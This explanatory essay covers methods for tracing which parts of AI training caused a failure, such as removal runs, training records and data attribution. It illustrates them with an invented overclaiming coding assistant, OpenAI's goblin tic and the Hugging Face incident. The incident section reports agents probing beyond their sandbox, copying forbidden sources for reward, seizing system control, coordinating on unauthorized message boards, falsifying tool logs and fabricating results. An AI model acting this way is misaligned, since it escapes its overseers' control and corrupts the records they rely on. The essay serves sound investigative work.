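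A relative risk below 2 does not prove that the substance was probably harmless to the plaintiff. The excess risk ratio, 1 − 1/RR, is only a lower bound for PN unless the exposure never prevents the disease, and the upper bound is often 1. If 8 of 20 runs failed with R and 5 of 20 without it, the ratio would be 0.375, and PN could be anywhere from 0.375 to 1.

The ratio can be far too low when the people in the study differ from the person in the lawsuit. Tian and Pearl construct a case in which a man dies after choosing to take a drug, and his family's lawyers sue the manufacturer. In an experiment that assigned the drug at random, 16 of 1,000 people died with it and 14 of 1,000 without it. The excess risk ratio is

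(0.016 − 0.014) / 0.016 = 0.125

The manufacturer would conclude that the drug was probably not to blame, but this invented example also includes records of people who chose for themselves whether to take it. Of the 1,000 who took the drug, 2 died, and of the 1,000 who avoided it, 28 died. According to the experiment, 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if none had taken the drug. Those who avoided it already account for all 28 deaths, so both of the users who died would have survived without it, and PN is 1.

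The same could happen with R. Suppose the company adds R only to models that seem too timid about reporting success, and that such models rarely learn to overclaim without it. An experiment on the company's models in general would include many that overclaim without R, so it would understate how often R was necessary in the models that received it. A removal run from the original checkpoint avoids this because it starts from one of those models.

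Epidemiologists also object that the excess risk ratio counts only cases that would not otherwise have occurred, a problem that remains even with a perfect removal run. If a chemical gives someone at 50 a cancer that they would otherwise have developed at 70, it has done harm, but a study that counts cancers by age 80 will record no difference. In the variant example, about 60 of every 90 failing runs would have failed without R, but R may still have produced the habit in some of those 60, as one of two sufficient causes can. The probability that R contributed may therefore be higher than PN, the probability that it was necessary. Training also has several stages, and Tian and Pearl describe PN and PS as too crude for such processes, where the steps between cause and effect also matter.

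### Cost, lost checkpoints and replacement data

Forty complete reruns are realistic for a small research model but rarely for a frontier one. How much training each run must repeat depends on when the signal was introduced. Removing R requires no new pretraining, and if R was introduced after 60% of the reinforcement learning, each removal run repeats only the remaining 40%. To remove D, the investigators must redo the fine-tuning and all of the reinforcement learning.

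When there are only a few removal runs, a failure is more informative than a success. A single failure shows that training from that checkpoint can produce the habit without R, but even after ten runs with no failures, the 95% upper limit for the failure rate without R is still 26%. A developer who can do only one extra run should consider removing every suspect at once, since a failure would then show that the rest of the training was enough to produce the habit.

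The necessary checkpoint may no longer exist. Saved training states take up a lot of storage, and developers have little reason to keep them all once a model is finished. If the earliest surviving checkpoint dates from 50 steps after R was introduced, a removal run from there keeps whatever R taught the model in those 50 steps. The habit might then persist even though R was necessary. Going back to a checkpoint from well before R is safer but means repeating more of the training. Older models are harder to investigate in any case. Anthropic has not examined its incident with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 as thoroughly as its other three, partly because the company trained that model on a significantly different mix of environments. (The other reason is that it found the incident much later.)

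Investigators who remove a signal must also decide what, if anything, to put in its place. If they delete the 5,000 transcripts in D, the model gets less fine-tuning. If they substitute 5,000 other transcripts, they introduce new data with its own patterns. They could also keep the transcripts and correct only the false reports, but this tests whether the false reports mattered, not whether the transcripts as a whole did. Removing R from the total reward gives the remaining rewards more relative weight. None of these choices is neutral, so it is worth trying two of them to see whether the result changes.

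A better grader, one that checks the command log and penalizes unsupported claims, is a poor replacement for R in this test, though the company will want to train with it anyway. If false reports fell from 12% to 2% under the new grader, the investigators could not conclude that R was necessary, because the new grader would also have suppressed a habit that came entirely from D.

Anthropic searched its production models and training data back to the Claude 4 series for the origin of the biased reasoning in Claude Mythos 5 and did not find a definitive root cause. It also compared two branches from a Mythos 5 checkpoint, but this tested the effect of adding tasks, so it is evidence about what reduces biased reasoning. To find out what produced it, Anthropic would have to remove a suspected cause from training and check whether the biased reasoning still appeared.

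Researchers have done this with smaller models. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* studies OLMo 2 7B, an open model. During direct preference optimization, a form of training that uses pairs of better and worse answers, the model began to comply with certain harmful requests it had previously refused. The researchers filtered out the training examples they thought responsible and retrained the model, and the harmful behavior decreased significantly. This tested removal directly on the model that failed, but a reduction is weaker evidence than a disappearance because the remaining data may contain other causes. In such experiments, it also helps to retrain with an equal number of examples deleted at random, to check that the improvement doesn't come from having less training.

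A small model can stand in for a large one, but it may not have the same redundancy. D might be enough to teach the habit to a large model but not to a small one, in which case R would be necessary only in the small model. Another shortcut is to continue training the finished assistant without R, but this tests whether the habit fades, and a habit can outlast the signal that created it. If developers can't retrain a model at all, they can still estimate the influence of individual examples, though with less certainty.

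### METR's call for root-cause investigations

Outside investigators have started asking for removal runs. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, proposed that companies systematically record such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead the investigations or at least review them closely. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, some involving fabricated results.

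METR wants investigators to establish what the agents did and under which conditions, then look for the root cause. They would check whether particular reinforcement learning runs had reinforced the misbehavior and whether the developer's planned fix would remove the cause. This would require them to run the models involved, reproduce the behavior in similar situations, read complete transcripts and interview staff. They would also use language models to search the training data for earlier episodes like it. For more thorough investigations, METR recommends ablation tests, in which researchers remove parts of the training data and observe how the behavior changes. These tests are removal runs if nothing else changes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggests publishing basic facts earlier.

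METR is right to ask for ablations in addition to access to the models and the data. Running the failed model shows how it behaves, and searching the data shows which suspected causes were present, but neither shows what the training would have produced without them. The proposal would be stronger if it also asked developers to remove suspected causes together, since removing one at a time could lead them to wrongly rule out each of two overlapping causes while the other still produces the failure.

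The investigations so far have been much narrower. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, agreed with OpenAI to examine only the agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration in the Hugging Face attack. Nearly all of the data came from one week in July. OpenAI has said that its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, but that was out of scope. Investigators working within these limits could describe the attack in detail without being able to identify which part of the training had led to it.

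Current rules do not fill the gap. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that OpenAI notified the European authorities about the incident, but that the EU's reporting rules do not require an independent outside investigation. For now, such investigations depend on agreements with the companies. Anthropic has signed one with METR for its own four incidents. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks, can be extended, and gives METR wide-ranging access, including to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's description of the agreement does not mention new training runs.

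## What the records of the original training run can show

The removal runs for the coding assistant left two possible histories. Either D preempted grader R, or both operated and each would have been enough on its own. More reruns would not help decide between them, because the question is whether R changed the weights of the model the company released, and every rerun trains a different model. Investigators therefore need traces, which are records from the original run, such as reward logs, checkpoints and saved attempts.

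### What each kind of trace can rule out

At the most basic level, the records can show that the signal R was active. A configuration file that lists R is weak evidence, because a bug may have kept R's scores out of the total reward. A log of every reward component for every attempt is much stronger evidence. If the totals add up only when they include R's scores, R counted toward the reward. If nobody logged the components but the company kept the totals, the attempts and the graders, investigators can rescore the attempts and make the same check.

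An active signal may still have been indifferent to the failure. To find out, investigators compare attempts at the same task and ask whether those with a false report earned more than those without. In a simple model of training, an attempt ends in a false report with probability q, and false reports earn Δ more reward on average than honest ones. The expected push toward false reports is then proportional to

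q × (1 − q) × Δ

The push is zero when q is 0 or 1, which was true of every task in the history where D preempted R. The average q across tasks was still 0.12, from which investigators could wrongly infer that attempts at the same task varied, so they have to check q for each task. If the logs show that attempts at the same task did vary and that false reports received more reward from R, investigators can rule out this kind of preemption. They can also split Δ by its sources. If false reports received 0.30 more from R and 0.10 more from the reward for finishing tasks, R supplied three quarters of the push at that point in training.

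A push toward the failure may have had no lasting effect, for example because a later penalty cancelled it, so investigators can test the saved checkpoints to see whether and when the failure became more common. The two remaining histories would produce different test results (again invented).

| Checkpoint from the original run | D preempted R | R and D both operated |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1% | 1% |
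| After fine-tuning on D, before R | 12% | 3% |
| Halfway through reinforcement learning | 12% | 8% |
| Finished model | 12% | 12% |

The most useful checkpoint is the one saved just before R began. If the habit's measured rate was already 12% there, the habit came first and R cannot have created it. If the rate was 3%, R remains a possible cause, but so does everything else that began at the same time, since reinforcement learning also brings new tasks and other rewards.

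Changes in R's weight can separate its effect from those of these companions. Suppose the company doubled R's weight after 150 steps and left the other rewards alone. If R was causing the habit, false reports should increase faster from about that step on. The acceleration is evidence for R only if it begins when the weight changed, because a rare behavior spreads faster as it becomes common even when the reward stays the same. By the formula above, the push is about nine times as strong at a rate of 10% as at 1%.

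The records are also more informative if the signal applied to only part of the training. If R scored bug fixes but not new features, a habit that R created should be more common on bug fixes, but there is no obvious reason to expect that of a habit from pretraining. Finding the habit equally common on both is weaker evidence against R, because models often show a rewarded habit in situations where nobody rewarded it.

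The most direct evidence in the records is a series of steps from the signal to the failure. Reading saved attempts in order, investigators might find the first unfounded report, the high score R gave it, and more reports like it soon afterward. The reruns left open the value of G, the variable for whether the model learned the habit from the grader. Such a series is evidence about G even without gradient-based methods, which can estimate how much a single attempt contributed. A model's written reasoning sometimes also includes guesses about what the grader rewards. These are helpful but not conclusive, since a model may write down a reason that had little influence on what it did.

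### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI's goblin investigation relied almost entirely on traces. It began in November 2025, when users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar and the company looked into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both to be included. OpenAI found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, but it did not consider the numbers especially alarming at the time.

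With GPT-5.4, users and staff noticed a larger increase, and a second analysis connected it to the Nerdy personality. This option added a system prompt (instructions that the model reads before the conversation) that asked for playful language and described the world as strange. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the "goblin" mentions, so mentions were about 78 times as frequent in them as in other responses. OpenAI reasoned that a general internet trend would have spread the mentions more evenly.

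The concentration of goblin mentions in Nerdy responses does not by itself show that training caused them. A model told to be playful might mention goblins more often even if no reward had encouraged it to, and OpenAI says that the prompt partly explains the quirkiness. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* says that Nerdy "drove" 66.7% of the mentions, but the figure shows only that this share of them occurred in Nerdy responses.

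OpenAI then audited its reinforcement learning records with the help of Codex, its coding agent. The Nerdy reward stood out from the others because it favored outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets. The audit rightly compared outputs within the same task, which removes differences between easy and hard tasks but doesn't isolate the effect of the word. An output with a goblin in it may be more playful throughout, and the reward was supposed to favor playfulness. OpenAI could replace "goblin" with "bug" in the saved outputs and score them again to see how much of the difference is due to the word. This distinction hardly matters for explaining the habit, since a reward that favors outputs with goblins in them reinforces the goblins along with everything else.

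The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, yet the model also mentioned goblins without it. OpenAI tracked the rate of mentions over training with and without the prompt and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion, though the rate without the prompt started much lower. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's ordinary style. The increase with the prompt also weakens the explanation that the prompt alone caused the mentions, because an unchanging prompt cannot account for a rise.

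The last step was the reuse of model outputs for fine-tuning, which OpenAI describes as a feedback loop because it makes the model even more likely to produce the tic. Besides the goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, the company identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tic words, while most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate. The variety of creatures is more consistent with a reward for creature metaphors than with a fashion for one word.

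### What the goblin evidence establishes

The traces make it very likely that the Nerdy reward was an actual cause of the goblins in Nerdy responses. It was active there, it favored outputs with creature words, and those words became more common as training went on. The evidence that it also caused the goblins in ordinary responses is good but weaker. Creature words rose in parallel in both kinds of response, which could be due to transfer from Nerdy responses or to a different signal that encouraged the words everywhere. The audit makes such a signal less likely, since the Nerdy reward stood out from the others. A stretch of training with the Nerdy reward switched off and everything else unchanged would be a better test.

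The published account reports no training run without the reward, so it doesn't show that the reward was necessary. Bogdanovici complains in a post on her personal blog, *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, that the account lacks absolute rates, confidence intervals and any estimate of how much the prompt, the reward and the fine-tuning data each contributed to the effect. The lack of a breakdown by cause is the most serious of these gaps, and more records of the same kind would fill only part of it.

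Retiring the Nerdy personality in March 2026 removed a prompt from the product but left the reward's effect on the weights unchanged. It was therefore not a removal run, even though mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking then fell. If all Nerdy users had moved to the ordinary style, mentions would have dropped by about two thirds without any change to the model.

The renewed rise in GPT-5.5, which launched without Nerdy, is the hardest part of the story to interpret. It is consistent with the model having inherited the habit from fine-tuning data. But a launch without Nerdy doesn't rule out the Nerdy reward having been used in training, and OpenAI doesn't say whether it was. If it was, the reward could have produced the habit again directly. It is also hard to judge the "many" examples in the fine-tuning data without knowing how many an unaffected dataset of that size would contain.

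A GPT-5.5 checkpoint from after fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning would help show whether the goblins came from the data or from a reward. Frequent goblins at that point would favor the data, and a rise only afterward would favor a reward. OpenAI could run this test without training anything. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that OpenAI later instructed GPT-5.5 in Codex never to talk about goblins or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The test would have to leave out that instruction, because otherwise the counts would reflect both the instruction and the training.

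### The training evidence in the Hugging Face report

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a far more serious failure with a less simple explanation. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and its shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), attribute the agents' behavior to several factors. The post names four patterns: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorized communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. OpenAI studied these patterns by using automated monitors to review the written reasoning, actions and final outputs from past training and evaluation runs.

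Agents probed their computing environment beyond the limits of their task more often as a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the activity progressed. Training sometimes rewarded this probing. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a positive reward. Another had to give a post a particular time through an interface that had no such function, so it took control of the system and changed the time that way, which was also rewarded. Probing was especially common when the tools or internet access that an agent expected were missing or broken.

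The report says that such rewards can reinforce the behavior. The post says only that reinforcement "may have contributed" to what the model did later. That caution is appropriate, because rewarded examples show that probing sometimes earned reward but not whether it increased reward on average. If most probing wasted effort and earned nothing, reward would be a poor explanation for the rise. The goblin audit compared outputs with and without the suspect words on the same tasks. Neither account of the Hugging Face incident reports such a comparison for probing, although OpenAI could presumably make one from its training records.

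OpenAI also found that agents occasionally improvised ways to communicate during training. It believes this began as a generalization from tasks that gave agents an official tool for working together. The explanation is plausible, and retraining without those tasks could test it.

The evaluation in which the failure occurred had 898 tasks, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them (22%). These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorized message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Agents were also more likely to join the board when they had a larger reasoning budget. Messages influenced at least one agent, which hesitated because it thought the next action was outside its instructions, then went ahead after another agent posted its approval. Other agents read the board and declined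 to take part.

These circumstances are compatible with the training explanation. Training may have given the model a tendency to look for ways around obstacles. An unsolvable task, a long time to work on it and encouragement from other agents may then have brought that tendency out. In Mackie's terms, the tendency and the circumstances could all be parts of one sufficient combination. Estimating how much each part contributed would require varying them separately.

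The experiments in the report and the post changed the evaluation conditions, and neither document describes a retraining test. In preliminary tests, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell to less than 1% of its baseline when the model ran with the software and system prompt that OpenAI uses in its products. The plainer evaluation setup therefore made a large difference, but this result doesn't identify which reward gave the model the tendency. The ablations that METR called for, according to The Decoder, would address that question. OpenAI may still be able to run some of them because it moved the model's checkpoints to restricted storage instead of deleting them.

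| Kind of trace | Goblins | Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| Signal active | Nerdy reward, under the Nerdy prompt | no single reward identified |
| Failure scored higher | in 76.2% of audited datasets | in individual examples |
| Failure rose in training | with and without the Nerdy prompt | probing and serious forms of communication |
| Rise followed dose | not reported | not reported |
| Failure concentrated | in Nerdy responses | where tools were missing or tasks unsolved |
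| Steps visible | creature words in outputs, then in fine-tuning data | reasoning and actions in rewarded attempts |

The online essay *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face* argues that the models were trying to satisfy the grader. It cites experiments in which OpenAI models became more likely to side with a grader against the user or developer after large-scale reinforcement learning. The essay acknowledges that these experiments don't prove what caused the incident. They involved other models and support only a general claim.

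### Growing capability

Models become more capable during reinforcement learning, so a rise in misbehavior may reflect new ability rather than a change in inclination. This explanation is weak for the goblin curves, because even the earliest checkpoint could write "goblin", but it is much more plausible for the Hugging Face evidence. During the training run that OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly level while serious forms, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. This pattern could result from reinforcement, or from agents trying as often as before and getting better at it.

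Longer attempts can have the same effect. Suppose an agent has a constant 0.1% chance of starting to probe at each action. It will probe in about 10% of attempts that last 100 actions and 18% of attempts that last 200. If attempts grew longer during training, probing per attempt would rise even though the chance of probing at each action stayed the same. This is a realistic concern because OpenAI found that participation in the message board rose with reasoning effort.

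To answer the objection, investigators should count failed attempts at probing as well as successful ones, and compare checkpoints over the same number of actions. They can also control for skill, for example by giving an early and a late checkpoint the same task, with the answers in an unlocked folder that the instructions put off limits. Both checkpoints are able to open the folder, so if the late one does so far more often, its inclination has changed. To connect the change to a particular reward, investigators would still need evidence about that reward, such as the behavior increasing with the amount of the reward, or a comparison with a training run that made similar progress without it.

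### Selective records

Investigators never see everything that happened in a run, and the way they choose records can create a pattern. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examined the Hugging Face incident, reports that OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts from the evaluation, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a sample can show how the attack proceeded but not how common the behavior was, because transcripts without those signs were not selected.

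OpenAI later provided 1,196 transcripts from a broader search for agents that had used the main message board. To check how complete this set was, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each one to a transcript. They concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity, but that the data captured only a little over 90% of that activity because many transcripts had gaps. This is a good check because it compares the transcripts with a separate record.

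Even the larger set includes only agents that found the board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, so it can't show how they differed from the agents that never looked. An investigation of training also needs ordinary cases. For the coding assistant, investigators should draw attempts at random from the entire original run and state how many they drew. If the company saved only the highest-scoring attempts and R favored false reports, those reports will look more common than they were.

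Capable agents can also tamper with the records. METR estimates that over 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had deliberately falsified, though every case it found was small and easy to spot. OpenAI says none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. Investigators can check for tampering by comparing transcripts with a record the agents could not change, such as a network log kept on a separate system.

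### Reviewers who know the outcome

OpenAI says it used hindsight to make its monitors better at detecting the kinds of behavior seen in the incident. This was reasonable for finding as many cases as possible, but a monitor tuned to catch more cases may also raise more false alarms. Their effect on the trend depends on when they occur. If the monitor wrongly flags 2% of attempts throughout training, it adds the same two points to the measured rate at every stage and creates no rise. If it is more likely to wrongly flag long and complicated attempts, and those become more common, the measured rate can rise even when the actual rate does not.

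As a check, investigators can hide the outcome from the reviewers. They can mix attempts from early and late in the run with attempts from an unrelated run, remove the dates, and have people who don't know the hypothesis label a random sample. They can then use these labels to calculate the monitor's error rate for each period. They can also run the monitor on the training of a model that did not misbehave. A similar rise there would suggest that the curve reflects reinforcement learning in general and has little to do with the failure.

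AI reviewers don't remove the problem. The independent investigators had too much text to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and that in one analysis it reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. They checked what they could by hand but expect some errors remain. A reviewer model from another developer, tested on transcripts that people have already labeled, would be safer.

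Hindsight can also influence the choice of suspect. An investigator who examines many rewards and reports the one that most favored the failure will find a suspect even if none of them caused it. A share of 76.2% requires at least 21 datasets (16 of 21). If OpenAI had audited only 21, and a harmless reward had an even chance of favoring creature words in each, it would favor them in at least 16 about 1.3% of the time. Among 50 harmless rewards, there would be roughly an even chance that at least one did so. This is a small worry in the goblin case because OpenAI had a reason to suspect the Nerdy training before it looked at the rewards. An investigator without such a lead should choose the suspect using half of the datasets and test it on the other half.

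## How the contribution of individual training examples is estimated

The records of the original run can show that false reports increased while R was in use, but they rarely show how much a particular transcript or scored attempt contributed. Researchers estimate such contributions with training data attribution, which reuses calculations from training. Training lowers a number called the loss, and a language model's loss on a text is lower the more likely the model is to write that text. The gradient describes how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and training uses it to adjust the weights. Investigators who have the data and the checkpoints can recompute the gradients and use them to estimate an example's effect on the original model without training a new one.

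### Two questions about one transcript

Investigators can ask two questions about one of the 5,000 transcripts in D, in which the earlier model claims that the tests passed without having run them. The counterfactual question is what the assistant would be like if the company had left this transcript out. The historical question is how far the transcript moved the model toward false reports during the actual training. The answers can differ because, without this transcript, the model might have learned the same thing from the next one.

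The influence function is the older method, and it answers the counterfactual question. It comes from robust statistics, where Hampel described it in 1974, and Koh and Liang applied it to neural networks in 2017. In the form given by Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, it is

change in m if z is left out ≈ (1/N) × ∇m(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ, z)

Here z is the training example, N is the number of training examples and θ stands for the finished model's weights. The quantity to explain is m, for example the loss on a false report, and ∇m(θ) is its gradient. ∇ℓ(θ, z) is the gradient of the training loss on z. H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. The symbol ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so the product is a single number.

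The formula assumes that training has reached a point where the gradients of all the examples sum to zero. Leaving out z makes the sum slightly nonzero, and the weights move until the gradients of the remaining examples sum to zero. The weights move further in directions where the loss is flat, which is why the formula contains the inverse of the curvature. If the result is positive, the loss on the false report would have been higher without z, so z made the report more likely.

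Large models rarely reach such a balance. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that the formula can hold under weaker conditions if training lasts long enough. Researchers have applied approximate versions of it to language models with 52 billion parameters.

### A TracIn sum over three checkpoints

TracIn, from Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, answers the historical question. In its ideal form, it records how much the loss on the output to be explained falls each time training uses the example. If every step uses one example, the scores of all the examples add up exactly to the total fall in that loss. Recording every step is impractical, so the usual version relies on saved checkpoints:

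TracIn(z, z′) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇ℓ(wᵢ, z) · ∇ℓ(wᵢ, z′)

In this formula, z is the training example, z′ is the output to explain, wᵢ are the weights at checkpoint i, and ηᵢ is the learning rate, or step size, used just before that checkpoint. The dot multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results, and Σᵢ sums the terms over the checkpoints. When the two gradients point in similar directions, a step that makes z more likely also makes z′ more likely.

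Suppose the company went through D three times during fine-tuning, used one transcript per step, and saved a checkpoint after each pass. The model in this invented example has only two weights, to keep the arithmetic short.

| Checkpoint | Step size | Gradient for the transcript | Gradient for the false report | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After pass 1 | 0.01 | (2, 1) | (3, −1) | 0.01 × (6 − 1) = 0.050 |
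| After pass 2 | 0.01 | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | 0.01 × (2 + 0) = 0.020 |
| After pass 3 | 0.005 | (1, −1) | (1, 2) | 0.005 × (1 − 2) = −0.005 |

The sum, 0.065, is the estimated amount by which the transcript lowered the loss on the false report, which makes the report about 7% more likely. The last pass slightly reduced the effect.

A transcript may get a positive score because it made phrases about tests more common in general, not because it taught the model to lie about tests. Investigators can check this by calculating the same score for an honest report on a similar task. They should also average over many false reports, since any single one may be unusual.

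TracIn measures only the immediate effect of each training step, not how later steps change that effect. Methods based on unrolled differentiation trace the effect of a small change in an example's weight through all the remaining steps. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) explains that these methods can therefore account for when an example appears in training. They again estimate a counterfactual effect, but for one particular run rather than for an idealized end point.

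### Redundant causes

The two questions have different answers in both histories that remain possible for the coding assistant. If R and D overdetermined the habit, leaving out either one changes little, so an accurate leave-one-out score is near zero for both. An investigator who added up these scores would conclude that nothing in the training had caused the false reports. Pruthi and colleagues note that deleting one of several near copies of an example may likewise have no effect, even though the copies matter together. TracIn would give both R and D positive scores because both moved the model toward the habit.

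If D preempted R, leaving out either one also changes little, but TracIn would give D a positive score and R a score near zero, because the model learned nothing from R. The historical question is therefore closer to actual causation here, although TracIn also counts effects that later training cancelled.

Individual scores can also hide how causes combine. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) describes a case with four groups of training data, in which a result occurs if training includes group 1 or 2 and also group 3 or 4. Removing any single group from the full set changes nothing. Removing groups 1 and 3 changes nothing either, but removing groups 1 and 2 prevents the result. All four groups play equivalent roles and so should have equal scores, but then adding up the scores cannot distinguish removing groups 1 and 3 from removing groups 1 and 2.

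Redundancy is common in language model data, and *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) gives it as one reason attribution works less well on such data.

### Tests against real retraining

The standard test of an attribution method is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers choose many random subsets of the training data, train a model on each, and measure its loss on some output. They add up the attribution scores of the examples in each subset and check whether the sums rank the subsets in the same order as the measured losses. A score of 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly, and 0 is the score expected by chance.

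*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates the influence function exactly, instead of approximating it, by working backward through every step of training. When the researchers left out a random 1% of the data, the method scored a nearly perfect 0.96 for a small image classifier and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model that they fine-tuned on instructions. Earlier methods scored about 0.25 on the first task and did no better than chance on the second. The researchers fixed the seed and the order of the data, so their predictions concern one specific model, which is what incident investigators need, instead of the average model that the same training would produce.

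However, leaving out a random 1% of the data is a mild test, and the scores fell as the researchers left out more, up to 20%. The method extrapolates from a tiny change in the data and becomes less accurate as the change grows. Leaving out all of D would be far beyond the range in which it worked best.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured the effect of a training example by removing it from a single training step and repeating the rest of the training. They found that attribution formulas estimate these effects much more accurately when they account for the optimizer. Most formulas assume plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with AdamW, which rescales each weight's updates and carries information over from earlier steps. For GPT-2, formulas that assumed plain gradient descent had rank correlations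 of 0.37 to 0.48 with the true effects, depending on the learning rate, while a version that accounted for AdamW reached 0.73 to 0.84. For Llama 3.2-1B, the correction raised the range from 0.16 to 0.33 up to 0.28 to 0.67.

The remaining error grew with the learning rate and with the number of training steps after the example. All of the reinforcement learning came after D, so estimates for the transcripts would probably be less reliable than estimates for attempts near the end of training.

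Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) show in *MathaMAGICal* that the MAGIC method can fail on long training runs. They trained small language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic. When they applied MAGIC to a whole run of 30,518 steps, 44.7% of the scores grew too large for the computer to represent. Limiting the scores' growth fixed the overflow, but the predictions were still close to chance. The method was accurate on stretches of 100 steps from saved checkpoints of a somewhat larger model.

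| Test | Model | Data left out | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Gemma-2B, fine-tuning | random 1% | 0.97 |
| Deng and colleagues | GPT-2, further pretraining | one example, one step | 0.73 to 0.84 |
| Deng and colleagues | Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuning | one example, one step | 0.28 to 0.67 |
| Lee and colleagues | 152 million parameters, 100 steps | random blocks of text | 0.86 to 0.99 |
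| Lee and colleagues | 86 million parameters, whole run | random blocks of text | 0.17 to 0.22 |

The rows use different tests, so small differences between them mean little. But the gap between the last two rows suggests that investigators of the coding assistant could reasonably apply attribution to a short stretch just after R began, remove the attempts with the highest scores, and repeat only that stretch to see whether the prediction holds. This takes much less compute than a full removal run, but it explains only that part of the training.

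Lee and colleagues also compared the scores of individual blocks with the effect of deleting a whole kind of data. Starting from a checkpoint that solved 17 of 200 test problems, they continued training without the worked examples, which were arithmetic problems in the same format as the test. The resulting models solved none of the 200 problems, compared with 148 when they deleted an equal amount of random data instead. Yet the worked examples' average attribution score was near zero, because the strongly helpful scores of some blocks offset the strongly harmful scores of others. An investigator who relied on the average would have dismissed data that the models needed to solve the problems. Part of the mismatch may arise because the scores covered 100 steps, while the deletion covered eight passes through the data.

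The share of extreme scores was a better guide. Ranking the four kinds of arithmetic data by this share gave the same order as the deletion experiment, though a random ranking would match one time in 24.

The MAGIC calculation takes about three to five times as much computing as the original training for each output that investigators want to explain, which is more than a single removal run takes. But as *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) points out, one calculation gives a prediction for every possible subset of the data. Investigators can also treat the average loss on several hundred false reports as one output. The method is therefore more attractive when there are many suspected causes than when there are two.

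It also requires training in which small changes to the data have steady, predictable effects. Ilyas and Engstrom explain that many standard training procedures lack this property, but that researchers can often modify them to have it. Investigators of a past failure can't modify the original training run, because it has already happened.

### Attribution when the seed changes the answer

A training example's score can be accurate for the original run but not hold when the model is retrained. Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimizers, and the rankings were almost uncorrelated (between −0.01 and 0.09). The patterns for whole kinds of data did recur. If investigators find that one transcript had the largest effect on the assistant in the original run, that gives them little reason to expect the same transcript to matter most if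 the company trains again. A finding about all transcripts with false reports, taken as a group, is more likely to carry over.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose that attribution should also explain this variation. Training on a given dataset produces a distribution of possible models, one for each set of random choices, and they define an example's influence as the change it makes to that distribution. An example can change the distribution without changing the average result. Suppose that without some of the transcripts, every training run would produce a model with 12% false reports, and that with them, half of the runs produce 0% and half produce 24%. The average is the same, but the transcripts make the outcome much less predictable. In a small experiment with handwritten digits, the researchers used attribution to find examples whose removal would mainly change the variance, and retraining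 confirmed the predictions.

This view also changes how to read poor test results. Removing one example from a large dataset has a tiny effect, which the differences between seeds can easily hide. Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, calculate how much the noise lowers a measured correlation:

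measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

In this formula, R is the number of retrainings per subset (not the grader), and λ is the variance between retrainings on the same data divided by the variance due to the choice of data. For the image classifier, λ was typically 3.43, so even a perfect attribution method would reach a correlation of only 0.48 with one retraining per subset and 0.77 with five. For GPT-2, λ was 0.39, and a perfect method would reach 0.85 with one retraining. Investigators should check how high a perfect method could have scored before they reject a method for a low score.

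### When the model writes its own training data

The transcripts in D existed before fine-tuning began, but during reinforcement learning the model itself wrote the attempts that R scored. Each attempt affected the weights and, through them, later attempts. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu and Wu, 2025) began the study of attribution for this kind of training. Its method scores recent attempts by their effect on a nearby checkpoint, so it mostly avoids having to trace an attempt's effect through later ones.

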